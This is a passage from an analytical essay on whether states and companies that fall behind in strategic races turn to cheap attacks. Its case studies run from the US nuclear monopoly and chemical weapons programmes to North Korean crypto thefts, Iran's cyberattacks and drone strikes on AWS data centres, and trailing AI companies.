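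Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons, and several American air force officers wanted to attack. Truman's government never adopted the idea. NSC-68, a strategy paper his advisers finished in April 1950, said that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans. It also said that bombing, though very damaging, would probably not force a surrender, and that Soviet armies could then overrun much of Europe and Asia.

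The military case for preventive war had been even weaker earlier. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen in mid-1947. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities and concluded that it would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The monopoly was therefore never a decisive strategic advantage, at least in the view of the people who held it. It is good evidence of how a determined state reacts to a frightening lead that isn't decisive, but provides little evidence of how a state would react to a decisive one.

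### After the gap closed

Truman responded to the Soviet test by approving work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. His decision fits the race models, in which a leader works harder when its rival gets closer.

Stalin took a larger risk after the Soviet nuclear test had narrowed the American lead, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that rivals attack because they are behind. He refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1949 but agreed to one in early 1950. A Soviet summary of his talks with Kim Il Sung that April lists the new Soviet bomb among the reasons the Americans were less likely to intervene. It also lists the Communist victory in China, which may have mattered more.

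Some statistical evidence supports the same pattern. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) expanded existing datasets on conflict between states to include indirect conflict, and found significantly more of it between pairs of states that both have nuclear weapons. The association may not be causal, since states that build nuclear weapons tend to have serious enemies anyway. Still, it suggests that low-level aggression can come from mutual deterrence as easily as from inferiority.

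### Testing the "poor man's atomic bomb"

The Soviet Union was a great power that could afford to catch up. The prediction that rivals will turn to cheap attacks is more plausible for poorer states. An earlier version of it is the claim that chemical and biological weapons are a "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap alternative for governments that can't get nuclear weapons. In November 1945, a report to the American Secretary of War warned that many countries could develop biological agents without vast expense. By 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney counted 23 foreign countries with confirmed or suspected chemical programmes and 10 with possible biological ones.

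In *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, Horowitz and Narang (2014) tested the claim statistically. They recorded which states sought or possessed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in each year from 1945 to 2000. By their count, 33 states sought and 31 possessed chemical weapons, while 16 sought and 11 possessed biological ones. They estimated whether seeking or having one kind of weapon changed the chance that a state would start seeking another. Some versions of the model also accounted for national wealth, shared borders, nuclear-armed allies, treaty membership and domestic unrest.

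Horowitz and Narang reported that states seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons were more likely to seek the other kinds too, so the weapons were complements at that stage. But states that already had nuclear weapons were far less likely to start seeking chemical or biological ones, perhaps because nuclear weapons already met the need. Horowitz and Narang took both results together as support for the popular idea.

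Poor Toulabi's doctoral dissertation, *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (2021), refuted that second result. In Horowitz and Narang's data, every nuclear power already had chemical weapons when it acquired nuclear ones. A state can't start seeking what it already has, so by the time these countries got the bomb, the model had already excluded them from the states that could start seeking chemical weapons. Most of them then kept their chemical weapons for a long time. The apparent loss of interest came from the order in which states had acquired their weapons.

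The data also had problems. Poor Toulabi found three inconsistent versions, and the one used for the published statistics left out some countries' programmes entirely. Many entries rested on vague American allegations. Afghanistan, for instance, was listed as seeking chemical weapons from 1982 to 1994, although one of the two sources for that entry described it as highly unlikely that the Afghan government had any such capability.

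He built a new dataset and ran the same models on it. The table compares the two studies' hazard ratios from the models without control variables. A ratio of 8 means that a state is eight times as likely to start seeking the weapon in a given year, so a yearly chance of 0.5% would become about 4%. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| A state that is ... | ... starts seeking | Horowitz and Narang | Poor Toulabi |
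|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | 8.0* | 3.1 |
| Seeking nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | 2.3* | 2.6* |
| Armed with nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | about 0* | 2.4 |
| Armed with nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | about 0* | 0.8 |
| Seeking chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons | 19.9* | 6.0* |

With the new data, there is no longer any sign that nuclear weapons satisfy the demand for cheaper ones. Poor Toulabi also writes that neither seeking nor having nuclear weapons has a significant effect on seeking chemical or biological weapons. That is slightly too strong, since his table has a significant ratio of 2.6 for biological weapons, although it falls to 1.6 and loses significance once he adds the controls. A lack of significance also doesn't prove that there is no effect. Only a handful of states ever sought two kinds of weapon at once, and a ratio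 of 3.1 from so few cases is compatible with a large effect or with none.

In both studies, states that sought chemical weapons were much more likely to go on to seek nuclear ones, as the last row shows. This is the opposite of settling for a cheap alternative. Wealth made no real difference in either study, which fits poorly with the idea of chemical weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb".

Both regressions estimate how a state's own nuclear status affects its other programmes, but neither directly tests the effect of a rival having the bomb. Poor Toulabi does consider rivals in a separate analysis of the combinations of conditions that precede a programme, and finds that nuclear-armed adversaries seldom mattered. When outside threats did play a part, the rival usually had chemical or biological weapons itself or stronger conventional forces. Domestic unrest also led some governments to these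 weapons. His evidence therefore counts against a rival's nuclear lead as the cause, but it doesn't rule out military inferiority in general, because some of these states faced rivals with stronger conventional forces.

### Egypt and Syria

Egypt fits the "poor man's" story better than any other country. Most of the sources Poor Toulabi reviews agree that Israel's attempt to get nuclear weapons spurred Egypt's interest in chemical ones. He dates the programme's start to about 1958 and possession to 1963, but warns that both dates are uncertain. Egyptian officials have repeatedly tried to deter Israeli nuclear use by hinting at chemical or biological retaliation, and Egypt has refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention unless Israel joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

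Egypt's use of the weapons fits less well. In the 1960s it used them in the Yemeni civil war against royalist forces that had no nuclear weapons or anything comparable, and some of those munitions probably came from the Soviet Union. The weapons served as a deterrent against Israel, the rival that supposedly motivated the programme, and Egypt didn't use them in the wars of 1967 or 1973.

Syria lagged behind Israel mainly in conventional forces. It lost badly to Israel in 1973, lost its Egyptian ally when Egypt made peace in 1979, and saw how weak its air force was when Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982. Poor Toulabi dates the start of Syria's own programme to 1979 and possession to 1986, based on circumstantial evidence. Some accounts say that Israel's nuclear weapons also influenced President Hafez al-Assad, but no internal Syrian record shows which fear came first. Syria was still trying to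 compete, since it sought to match Israel's military strength at the same time and later built what international inspectors judged was very likely a nuclear reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007.

Israel is the clearest case of a government choosing a cheap weapon because it could not yet build the bomb. According to the historian Avner Cohen, whose work Poor Toulabi follows, David Ben-Gurion wanted two weapons of last resort in 1955. Nuclear weapons would take many years, so he ordered a crash project to develop chemical ones before another war with Egypt could break out. Israel has never confirmed any of this. If Cohen is right, chemical weapons were a stopgap for a state that fully intended to build nuclear ones.

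### Iraq and Iran

Iraq pursued chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at the same time. Poor Toulabi dates its pursuit of chemical weapons to 1971 and its possession of them to 1983, and notes that it was already seeking nuclear weapons before it started on biological ones. Iraq therefore did not turn to cheaper weapons after failing to get nuclear ones. Hal Brands and David Palkki studied captured Iraqi records, which give unusually direct evidence of motive, and found that Saddam Hussein wanted the bomb partly so that Arab armies could fight Israel conventionally without fear of an Israeli nuclear strike.

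Iraq's chemical weapons had a more immediate use. Iraq fired them at Iranian troops, whose mass attacks were pushing it back, and later at its own Kurdish population. Neither target had nuclear weapons, and Iran had no chemical weapons when the attacks began. Iraq was responding to a bad military situation, but its main disadvantage was in manpower.

Iran responded to Iraq's lead in chemical weapons by seeking the same weapons. After Iraq's chemical attacks intensified in 1983, Iranian officials began to hint at retaliation, and Iran probably started its own programme around 1985. It produced agents in 1987 and 1988, ended the programme after the ceasefire, and had destroyed its stocks by early 1992, according to its later declarations.

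### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union, a nuclear superpower, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. It had worked on such weapons since the 1920s, and in the early 1970s it secretly built a much bigger programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The timing does not fit the idea that it wanted a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 the two superpowers signed an arms agreement that reflected rough nuclear parity and the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons.

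*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) attributes much of the programme to lobbying by scientists. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that the Soviet Union had fallen behind the West in molecular biology and that military money could help it catch up. Many Soviet officials also believed that the American programme had continued in secret. Much of this account comes from former insiders, because the military archives remain closed. If it is accurate, a perceived gap did contribute to the programme, but the gap was in biology, and Moscow was trying to close it.

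Poor Toulabi adds that only the American and Soviet biological programmes aimed to kill on the scale of nuclear weapons and were large and sophisticated enough to do it. Most of the others were small and had limited aims, such as assassination or battlefield use, so although cheap programmes existed, they weren't equivalent to the bomb.

States that acquired nuclear weapons did not always lose interest in chemical weapons. Britain tested its first nuclear weapon in 1952 and decided in 1956 to abandon offensive chemical weapons. But France, which first tested a nuclear weapon in 1960, was still announcing plans for new chemical weapons in 1987.

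| Programme | Did a gap come first? | Evidence of motive | Was the state still trying to match its rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | Partly; a small project came before it | Good | Yes |
| Egypt, chemical | Probably, though the dates are unclear | Later statements and second-hand accounts | Yes, in conventional arms |
| Syria, chemical | Yes, mainly conventional | Circumstantial | Yes |
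| Israel, chemical | It feared war before it had a bomb | One historian's reconstruction | Yes, it was seeking nuclear weapons |
| Iraq, several kinds | Against Israel, yes; against Iran, in manpower | Good for nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Iran, chemical | Yes | Public statements and later declarations | Yes, with the same weapon |
| Soviet biological expansion | Not in nuclear weapons; perhaps in biology | Mostly former insiders | Yes |

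The last column counts against the strong form of the attack prediction, because none of these states gave up competing and turned to cheap weapons instead. The cases aren't a random sample, and a list of weapons programmes would leave out any state that gave up and did nothing. But it should include a state that gave up and sought cheap weapons, and it is hard to find one.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

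The Soviet Union's first nuclear test ended the American monopoly in 1949, although at the end of that year the Soviets had a handful of bombs at most and the United States had well over a hundred. Within some years a small Soviet force could destroy American cities, and after that, extra warheads gave the United States less and less advantage. AI has no known threshold equivalent to the first nuclear test. A laggard that needs twelve months to match the leader's current model will find that the leader has a better one by then.

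As nuclear weapons advanced from atomic to hydrogen bombs, the Soviet Union narrowed the American lead but did not close it. It took 49 months to match the first American atomic test and about three years to match the first American two-stage hydrogen bomb. Nuclear rivals could tolerate the remaining gap because each could eventually destroy the other despite it. If AI keeps improving, and especially if it speeds up its own improvement, a laggard may never reach a level at which the remaining gap stops mattering. That would give it a longer-lasting reason for fear than Stalin had. But unlike a partly built bomb, the AI it has built so far can still be used and sold.

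An AI model is also much easier to copy than a bomb. After Fuchs handed over a design, the Soviet Union still needed four years, a reactor and a vast mining operation to build a weapon. Someone who steals an AI model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, doesn't require a spy, because an ordinary customer can collect those outputs. A thief gets only the current model, though, and a shortage of chips can slow a laggard in roughly the way a shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet Union. Even so, a laggard in AI has better reasons to expect to stay close than the Soviet Union had in 1945, when it kept pursuing a bomb despite the American lead.

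## Cheap attacks by North Korea and Iran

North Korea and Iran can't build frontier AI or match the United States in conventional arms, and both mount cheap attacks on richer countries. If being outclassed drives states to such attacks, the effect should be visible in these two countries.

### How North Korea's thefts grew

North Korea was training hackers decades before anyone had a lead in AI. *Hacker attacks are bringing the North Korean government billions of dollars*, a UA.News summary of CNN reporting, dates the country's cyber programme to the 1980s. A school for gifted children opened in Pyongyang, and its best pupils went on to military universities and then to a secret hacking unit. In 2014 North Korean hackers broke into Sony Pictures over *The Interview*, a comedy about assassinating Kim Jong Un, and leaked the company's correspondence. In 2016 they tried to steal nearly $1 billion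 from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. They then mainly targeted cryptocurrency businesses, which hold large sums that a thief can move in minutes. Pyongyang denies any involvement in the hacking.

The tracing firm Chainalysis estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $6.75 billion in cryptocurrency by the end of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea stole $2.57b of crypto in 2025, report says* (the headline is in Singapore dollars). The figures below for 2024 and early 2026 come from CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026), which cites TRM Labs, another tracing firm, for the 2026 figure.

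| Period | Stolen by North Korea | Largest single theft |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | DMM Bitcoin, $308 million |
| 2025 | about $2 billion | Bybit, $1.5 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $643 million | KelpDAO, $292 million |
| 29 October 2026 | $6.3 billion | Binance, the whole sum |

In the Bybit theft of February 2025, the hackers broke into the computer of a developer at the company that supplied the exchange's wallet software. They then altered the software so that Bybit's staff saw a routine transfer on their screens while approving one that gave away control of the wallet.

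The Binance theft was four times as large. The exchange first traced the break-in to an engineer's laptop and later found further breaches, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). The thieves moved the money out in about 20 minutes. The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* reports that other companies froze roughly $2.8 billion, leaving the thieves with $3.6 billion. That was still more than they had taken in any previous year. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, its name for the group it had also blamed for the Bybit theft. The group may have only a dozen or so members.

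The timing of the largest thefts, in 2025 and 2026, is weak evidence that they were a reaction to America's lead in AI, because the totals depend on a few big successes and are a poor measure of how hard the hackers were trying. Fortune (2023) reported that proceeds were down by around 75% in the first part of 2023. They also fell from about $1.7 billion in the first half of 2025 to $643 million in the first half of 2026, and two thefts made up nine-tenths of the 2026 figure. Over the same six months, TRM Labs counted 207 cryptocurrency hacks by attackers of all kinds, the most it had ever recorded in half a year. Investigators see signs of AI in TraderTraitor's recent work, but better tools would help the group steal whether or not it cared who leads in AI.

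### Where the money goes

A United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea until 2024 reported that cyber theft brought in about half of the country's foreign currency and paid for about 40% of its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. These are the best-known estimates, but they are rough, because the panel was passing on figures from member governments and nobody outside the North Korean government has seen the accounts.

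Firmer evidence that hacking funds weapons is that North Korea's Munitions Industry Department, which oversees weapons production, runs its own hacking operations, according to CNA's *How hacking became a key weapon for sanctions-hit North Korea*. Some of the proceeds buy oil and raw materials instead, but that hardly weakens the link, because it frees other money for missiles.

Lee Ho-ryung of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses told CNA that the Binance theft equalled about one-sixth of North Korea's annual national income, while the country's exports in 2025 came to $420–430 million. After the freezes, the thieves still held more than eight times that export total. They will lose some of it to laundering. TRM Labs estimates that 75–85% of stolen money usually reaches Pyongyang, but that much of the Binance money can't get there unless the thieves recover some of the frozen funds.

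North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, ten years before the Bangladesh theft, and has kept building bombs and missiles while stealing. The theft therefore complements military competition and helps pay for it. It is also a poor example of cheap disruptive misuse, since the hackers want money and would presumably prefer their victims to stay in business. North Korea never entered the frontier AI race, so it can't have abandoned that race for hacking.

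Military weakness can indirectly encourage theft. North Korea built nuclear weapons largely because it feared stronger enemies. The weapons brought sanctions, which made stolen money more valuable. A wider American lead in AI might add to North Korea's fear, but the sanctions and the shortage of money would exist without that lead.

Attribution also does little to deter North Korea, because there is hardly anything left to sanction. Private firms blamed it for the Binance theft within a day and the FBI did so within two, although President Trump told reporters "We don't know if it's North Korea", as Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026) reported. In the earlier formula for misuse, if attribution is certain (*s* = 1) but the loss from retaliation is only 5, and the other values are unchanged, the attack is worth 15 − 1 − 5 = +9. A state with normal trade would have far more to lose, which fits the earlier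 argument that punishment restrains rivals with good prospects. But North Korea's prospects were poor long before anyone had a lead in AI.

### Stuxnet and Iran's reply

Before Iran became known for its own cyberattacks, a computer worm called Stuxnet sabotaged the centrifuges at Natanz, where the country enriched uranium. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet, though neither government has acknowledged doing so.

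The computers that controlled the centrifuges weren't connected to the internet, so Stuxnet had to spread through USB sticks and local networks. It searched for the controllers that ran the centrifuge motors and did nothing if it found other equipment. It normally waited for weeks, then ran the motors well above their usual speed for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes. It hid these changes from the operators. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and researchers who studied inspectors' records attribute much of that to the worm. Security companies identified Stuxnet in the summer of 2010.

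Iran's best-known attacks on other countries followed within about two years. On 15 August 2012, the Shamoon malware wiped the data from some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. The attack disrupted office work for weeks but didn't stop oil production. From late 2011 to mid-2013, hackers also flooded the websites of American banks with traffic so that customers couldn't log in. In 2016, American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks, saying they had worked for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had hit 46 companies, and had cost the victims tens of millions of dollars.

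An internal National Security Agency (NSA) memo, written in 2013 and published by The Intercept in 2015, is unusually good evidence of the motive for the bank attacks. It says intercepted communications indicated that the attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. Those activities probably include Stuxnet, but the wording is broad, and Iran had other recent grievances. Several Iranian nuclear scientists had been murdered, and the first attacks on the banks came in December 2011, as Congress was passing severe sanctions on Iran's central bank.

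The evidence that the Aramco attack was retaliation is weaker. Data-wiping malware had hit Iran's oil industry in April 2012, and according to the NSA memo, Shamoon was a sign that Iran had learned from that attack. Copying a method doesn't prove a motive of revenge, but using a wiper against a rival's oil company four months later does look like retaliation.

The attackers publicly gave other reasons. The group that claimed the Aramco attack complained about Saudi policy in Syria, Bahrain and elsewhere, while the group behind the bank attacks said it was protesting an anti-Islamic film. If the American attributions are right, at least the explanation about the film was a cover story.

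These attacks come closer to misuse than North Korea's thefts do, because they caused harm without interfering with American or Israeli military programmes. But Iran had been behind both countries for decades, while the sabotage of its nuclear programme and the tightening of sanctions came shortly before the attacks. Iran also kept building centrifuges, and by late 2013 it had about 19,000, roughly twice as many as in early 2010. Like North Korea, it used cyberattacks while continuing the larger competition.

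### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The United States and Israel had begun an air offensive in late February that killed Iran's leader, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. The Uptime Institute, which advises on data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

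AWS first described "objects" that had caused sparks and fire, and blamed drones only on 2 March, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). Amazon said that drones directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. AWS's posts, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), list structural damage, lost power, and water damage from putting out fires.

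AWS divides each region into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centres that are meant to back each other up. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE, so many customers' backups failed along with their main systems. Nearly 60 AWS services, including rented servers, file storage and databases, went down, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*. The outages disrupted some banks. AWS told customers to copy their data and move their systems to other parts of the world.

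Bahrain then lost a second zone. AWS dates the loss to April, and *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes it to another drone strike. But a customer's log on the monitoring site IsDown (2026) shows trouble in another Bahrain zone by 24 March, so either the damage started earlier or there were two separate problems. With both zones down, the whole Bahrain region became unavailable. In early September the database company MongoDB was still telling customers, in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that they could neither move their Bahrain databases nor restore them from backups held there.

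On 15 September AWS announced that it couldn't restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three UAE zones. It said the damage had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain, one UAE cloud data*, 2026). Most Bahrain customers had left before the second zone failed. Customers whose only copy of their data was in Bahrain or in that UAE zone lost it, and *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes the loss as permanent. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

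In late July, after President Trump suspended a ceasefire, the Revolutionary Guards claimed two further strikes on Amazon's buildings in Bahrain. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* reported, without independent confirmation, their claim that the first strike used several cruise missiles. Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline since the spring, so even successful strikes would have caused its customers little further disruption.

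### What the strikes did to AI plans in the Gulf

The damaged sites were general-purpose cloud facilities. The UAE is also building a campus specifically for AI, with American partners and a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion computing cluster whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location, near an air base that hosts American troops, hadn't been public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters.

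The UAE now plans to spread most of the campus over several locations instead of a single 10-square-mile site, according to sources cited by Reuters in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, published in The Straits Times. Officials are considering building halls underground and storing the most sensitive data in mountain vaults. Three of the sources said the new design includes interceptors and electronic jamming against drones and missiles.

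It is unclear how much the strikes have set the project back. Reuters relied on anonymous sources and couldn't determine the effect on costs or timing. Construction of the first phase continues, and G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was going as planned. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presents the same Reuters report as proof that the UAE was "dismantling" its plans, an exaggeration that suits the Iranian government. OpenAI hasn't signed the lease for its expected fifth of the campus, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. But the partners announced the campus in May 2025, nine months before the war, so the delay may have other causes.

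### The price of a drone

Analysts usually estimate that a Shahed-136, Iran's best-known attack drone, costs $20,000 to $50,000. Amazon hasn't published the value of what it lost, but a conventional data centre costs roughly $10 million per megawatt, excluding computers, so a 30-megawatt building would cost about $300 million. Iran could buy 6,000 drones for that amount at $50,000 each. Even if air defences shot down 19 out of every 20, each hit would cost Iran $1 million, about 1/300 of the building's cost.

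A data centre full of AI chips is an even better target. Stargate UAE costs $30 billion for one gigawatt, or $30 million per megawatt. One drone could stop undamaged computers at such a site by cutting their power or cooling, though it wouldn't destroy the whole site.

For a country considering a drone strike, the likely retaliation normally matters more than the price of the drone. A strike on an American company in peacetime could start a war. In March 2026 the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, so attacking one more target added comparatively little to the retaliation Iran could expect.

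AWS opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022. Their data centers were exposed, and Iran had suitable, cheap drones throughout. American companies were already well ahead of Iran in AI when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but Iran did not attack for more than three years after that. It attacked within days of the start of the American and Israeli bombing.

### Iran's stated reasons

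Iran gave varying explanations for the attacks, all related to the war. In March the Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the Bahrain attack and said it was meant to identify the data centres' role in supporting American military and intelligence activity, according to Mail.ru's *В КСИР заявили об ударе по дата-центру Amazon в Бахрейне*. TechTarget reports that Iran's justification was Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Amazon and Google provide cloud services to the Israeli government and military. The Guards said the first of the July strikes was retaliation for American bombing of the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Iran's general position is that any facility the American military uses for strikes on Iran is a legitimate target, according to NDTV's *Iran Claims It Attacked Amazon Data Centre In Bahrain*.

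The timing and the other targets support Iran's claims in this case, though Iranian claims generally deserve suspicion, especially after the cover story for the bank attacks. Iran was also firing at American bases and strategic infrastructure across the Gulf, so the data centres were part of a much wider retaliation.

Iran's next threats are the best evidence that AI mattered. In March the Guards declared that sites in the region linked to 18 American technology and AI companies, including Microsoft, Intel and Oracle, were legitimate targets, according to the Chinese business report *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (凤凰网, 2026). The video about Stargate UAE followed in April. American forces also run AI models on Amazon's cloud, although they haven't disclosed whether the strikes affected them. Iran plainly understood that these sites were valuable to its enemies. An AI lead could therefore make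 data centres more attractive targets once a country is at war, which is a narrower claim than saying that the lead provokes the attack.

Attacking a private communications company in wartime has an old precedent. In the Spanish-American War of 1898, American forces attacked a British-owned telegraph company's lines in Cuba because the company was carrying Spanish military messages. The company later sought compensation, but a tribunal ruled that the attack was justified.

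The strikes matter for MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage, because they show that a middling military power can put commercial data centres out of action for months with cheap weapons. But the damaged sites weren't known to be training frontier models, and no one has shown that the strikes slowed an American AI company's research. They also leave open whether a rival would risk attacking an AI project in peacetime to stop it from getting ahead.

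### Does cyber favour the weak?

Many officials have called cyberattacks a weapon of the weak. They argue that malware is cheap, that attackers can hide, and that defenders have to protect everything while attackers need only one way in. In 2010 William Lynn, then the American deputy defence secretary, wrote that a dozen determined programmers could threaten his country's global logistics network.

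Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, used Stuxnet to argue nearly the opposite in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). He points out that besides writing the malicious code, the attackers needed detailed intelligence about Natanz, engineers who understood centrifuges, equipment for testing, and a way to get the worm inside, a combination few states have. Stuxnet still delayed Iran's programme only modestly. Lindsay concludes that cyber weapons add somewhat to the power of states that are already strong. Rebecca Slayton reached a compatible result in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), estimating that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran.

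Iran's response supports Lindsay. Wiping office computers and blocking bank websites takes far less knowledge than breaking a particular machine while its operators see normal readings. Iran's attacks also had more limited effects, and Aramco kept pumping oil. Russia, a major cyber power, launched the most costly cyberattack to date, NotPetya in 2017, which caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide.

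North Korea is the harder case for him. A group of perhaps a dozen people took $6.3 billion in 20 minutes, which sounds much like Lynn's warning. But they depend on a large organisation. South Korea's military puts the North's cyber force at about 8,400, a fifth more than two years earlier, and the state selects and trains its hackers from childhood. The operation is cheap compared with an air force, but a poor state couldn't set one up quickly after falling behind. Stealing money is also easier than causing lasting physical damage, because the thief needs to understand one company's payment system, not how a centrifuge works or how a power grid fails.

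Weak states can also use hacking tools developed by strong ones. WannaCry, the 2017 malware that locked computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals, spread using a tool that had leaked from the NSA. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack. Lindsay's argument rests on how scarce the engineering knowledge Stuxnet required was in 2010, so it will be much weaker if AI models can supply that knowledge.

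Lindsay also argued that states find cyberattacks most attractive while deterrence is working, because such attacks can hurt an enemy without starting a war. Iran's conduct fits this argument. In 2012 it wiped data and blocked websites, and in 2026, once the war was under way, it sent drones. No known Iranian cyberattack has disabled a cloud region for six months, although Iran may have tried and failed without anyone disclosing it.

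## How trailing AI companies respond to a leader

The companies that build frontier AI models fall behind one another and catch up several times a year, so they provide many more examples of how a laggard reacts than North Korea and Iran, which were never contenders in frontier AI. However, none of the companies' recent leads has lasted long.

### Seven weeks at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 spent about a year at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by June 2026 the top spot had changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest run after GPT-4, at just over three months. A run ends when another model takes the top spot, even if the same company made both models.

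Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by only four months on average.

A trailing AI company faces a gap that it or similar companies have closed before. In the patent-race models, firms this close compete hard, as the leading AI companies do. Their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would respond to the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted, and even weaker evidence of how they would respond to a decisive strategic advantage.

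Gaps in money and customers may last longer than gaps in benchmark scores. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto thinks other companies will struggle to catch Anthropic and OpenAI, citing revenue as well as capability.

### Companies that quit and companies that spent more

Three well-funded start-ups stopped trying to build frontier models in 2024. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI raised their spending while behind. xAI's latest large funding round raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

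| Company | Earlier position | What it did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 | March 2024: most staff left for Microsoft, which reportedly paid about $650 million | A switch to serving businesses |
| Adept | Raised $350 million in March 2023 | June 2024: its chief executive and part of the team joined Amazon | Building its own general models would have taken too much fundraising |
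| Character.AI | Raised $150 million in March 2023 | August 2024: its founders returned to Google, which reportedly paid $2.7 billion | Good models were available from other companies |
| Meta | Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025 | June 2025: paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive | Missing superintelligence would cost more than overspending |
| xAI | Started in 2023, the year of GPT-4 | Raised $6 billion in May 2024, $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026 | Faster growth in computing and models |

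Adept is the clearest example of a company that lacked capital. Character.AI partly fits too, since its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become "insanely expensive" for a start-up. Neither company said that a rival's lead had made the effort hopeless. But a lack of capital is hard to separate from the effect of a rival's lead, because investors are less willing to fund a company they expect to lose.

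Inflection is the best candidate for a company discouraged by a rival's lead, since it left the race only nine months after raising $1.3 billion. Twelve days before its deal with Microsoft, it released a model that came close to GPT-4 in Inflection's own tests, so it didn't leave because its technology was hopelessly behind. Its chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users, far fewer than ChatGPT, and Inflection hadn't found a good way to make money from them.

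These companies and their founders also had good alternatives to staying in the race. Character.AI could build its product on other companies' models. Many of the companies' best people, including the founders, kept working on AI at Microsoft, Amazon and Google, where they had far more computing power.

Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. In the earlier payoff comparison, he was assigning a large loss to quitting. The company's advertising business also made enough money for it to act on that belief. Meta's capital spending rose from $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, although some of that supported advertising and other services.

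Access to capital is a better predictor of what these five companies did than how far behind they were, though the sample is small and hand-picked. A state resembles Meta more than Adept because it can raise money without persuading investors that it will win, and it can't sell itself to the leader.

### Cheaper ways to stay in the race

Laggards also have options that cost less than a new data centre. Some Chinese companies distil American models, for example, and Meta recruited heavily from its rivals in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive disputed his account. Hiring a rival's researcher weakens the rival while strengthening the laggard, so it partly resembles sabotage in Lazear's promotion contests. But it is usually legal, and OpenAI could respond by paying its staff more.

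Trailing companies can also attract customers with lower prices. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it charged about one twenty-seventh as much per unit of text as OpenAI charged for o1. Leaders cut prices too, as OpenAI did that June when it reduced the price of o3 by 80%.

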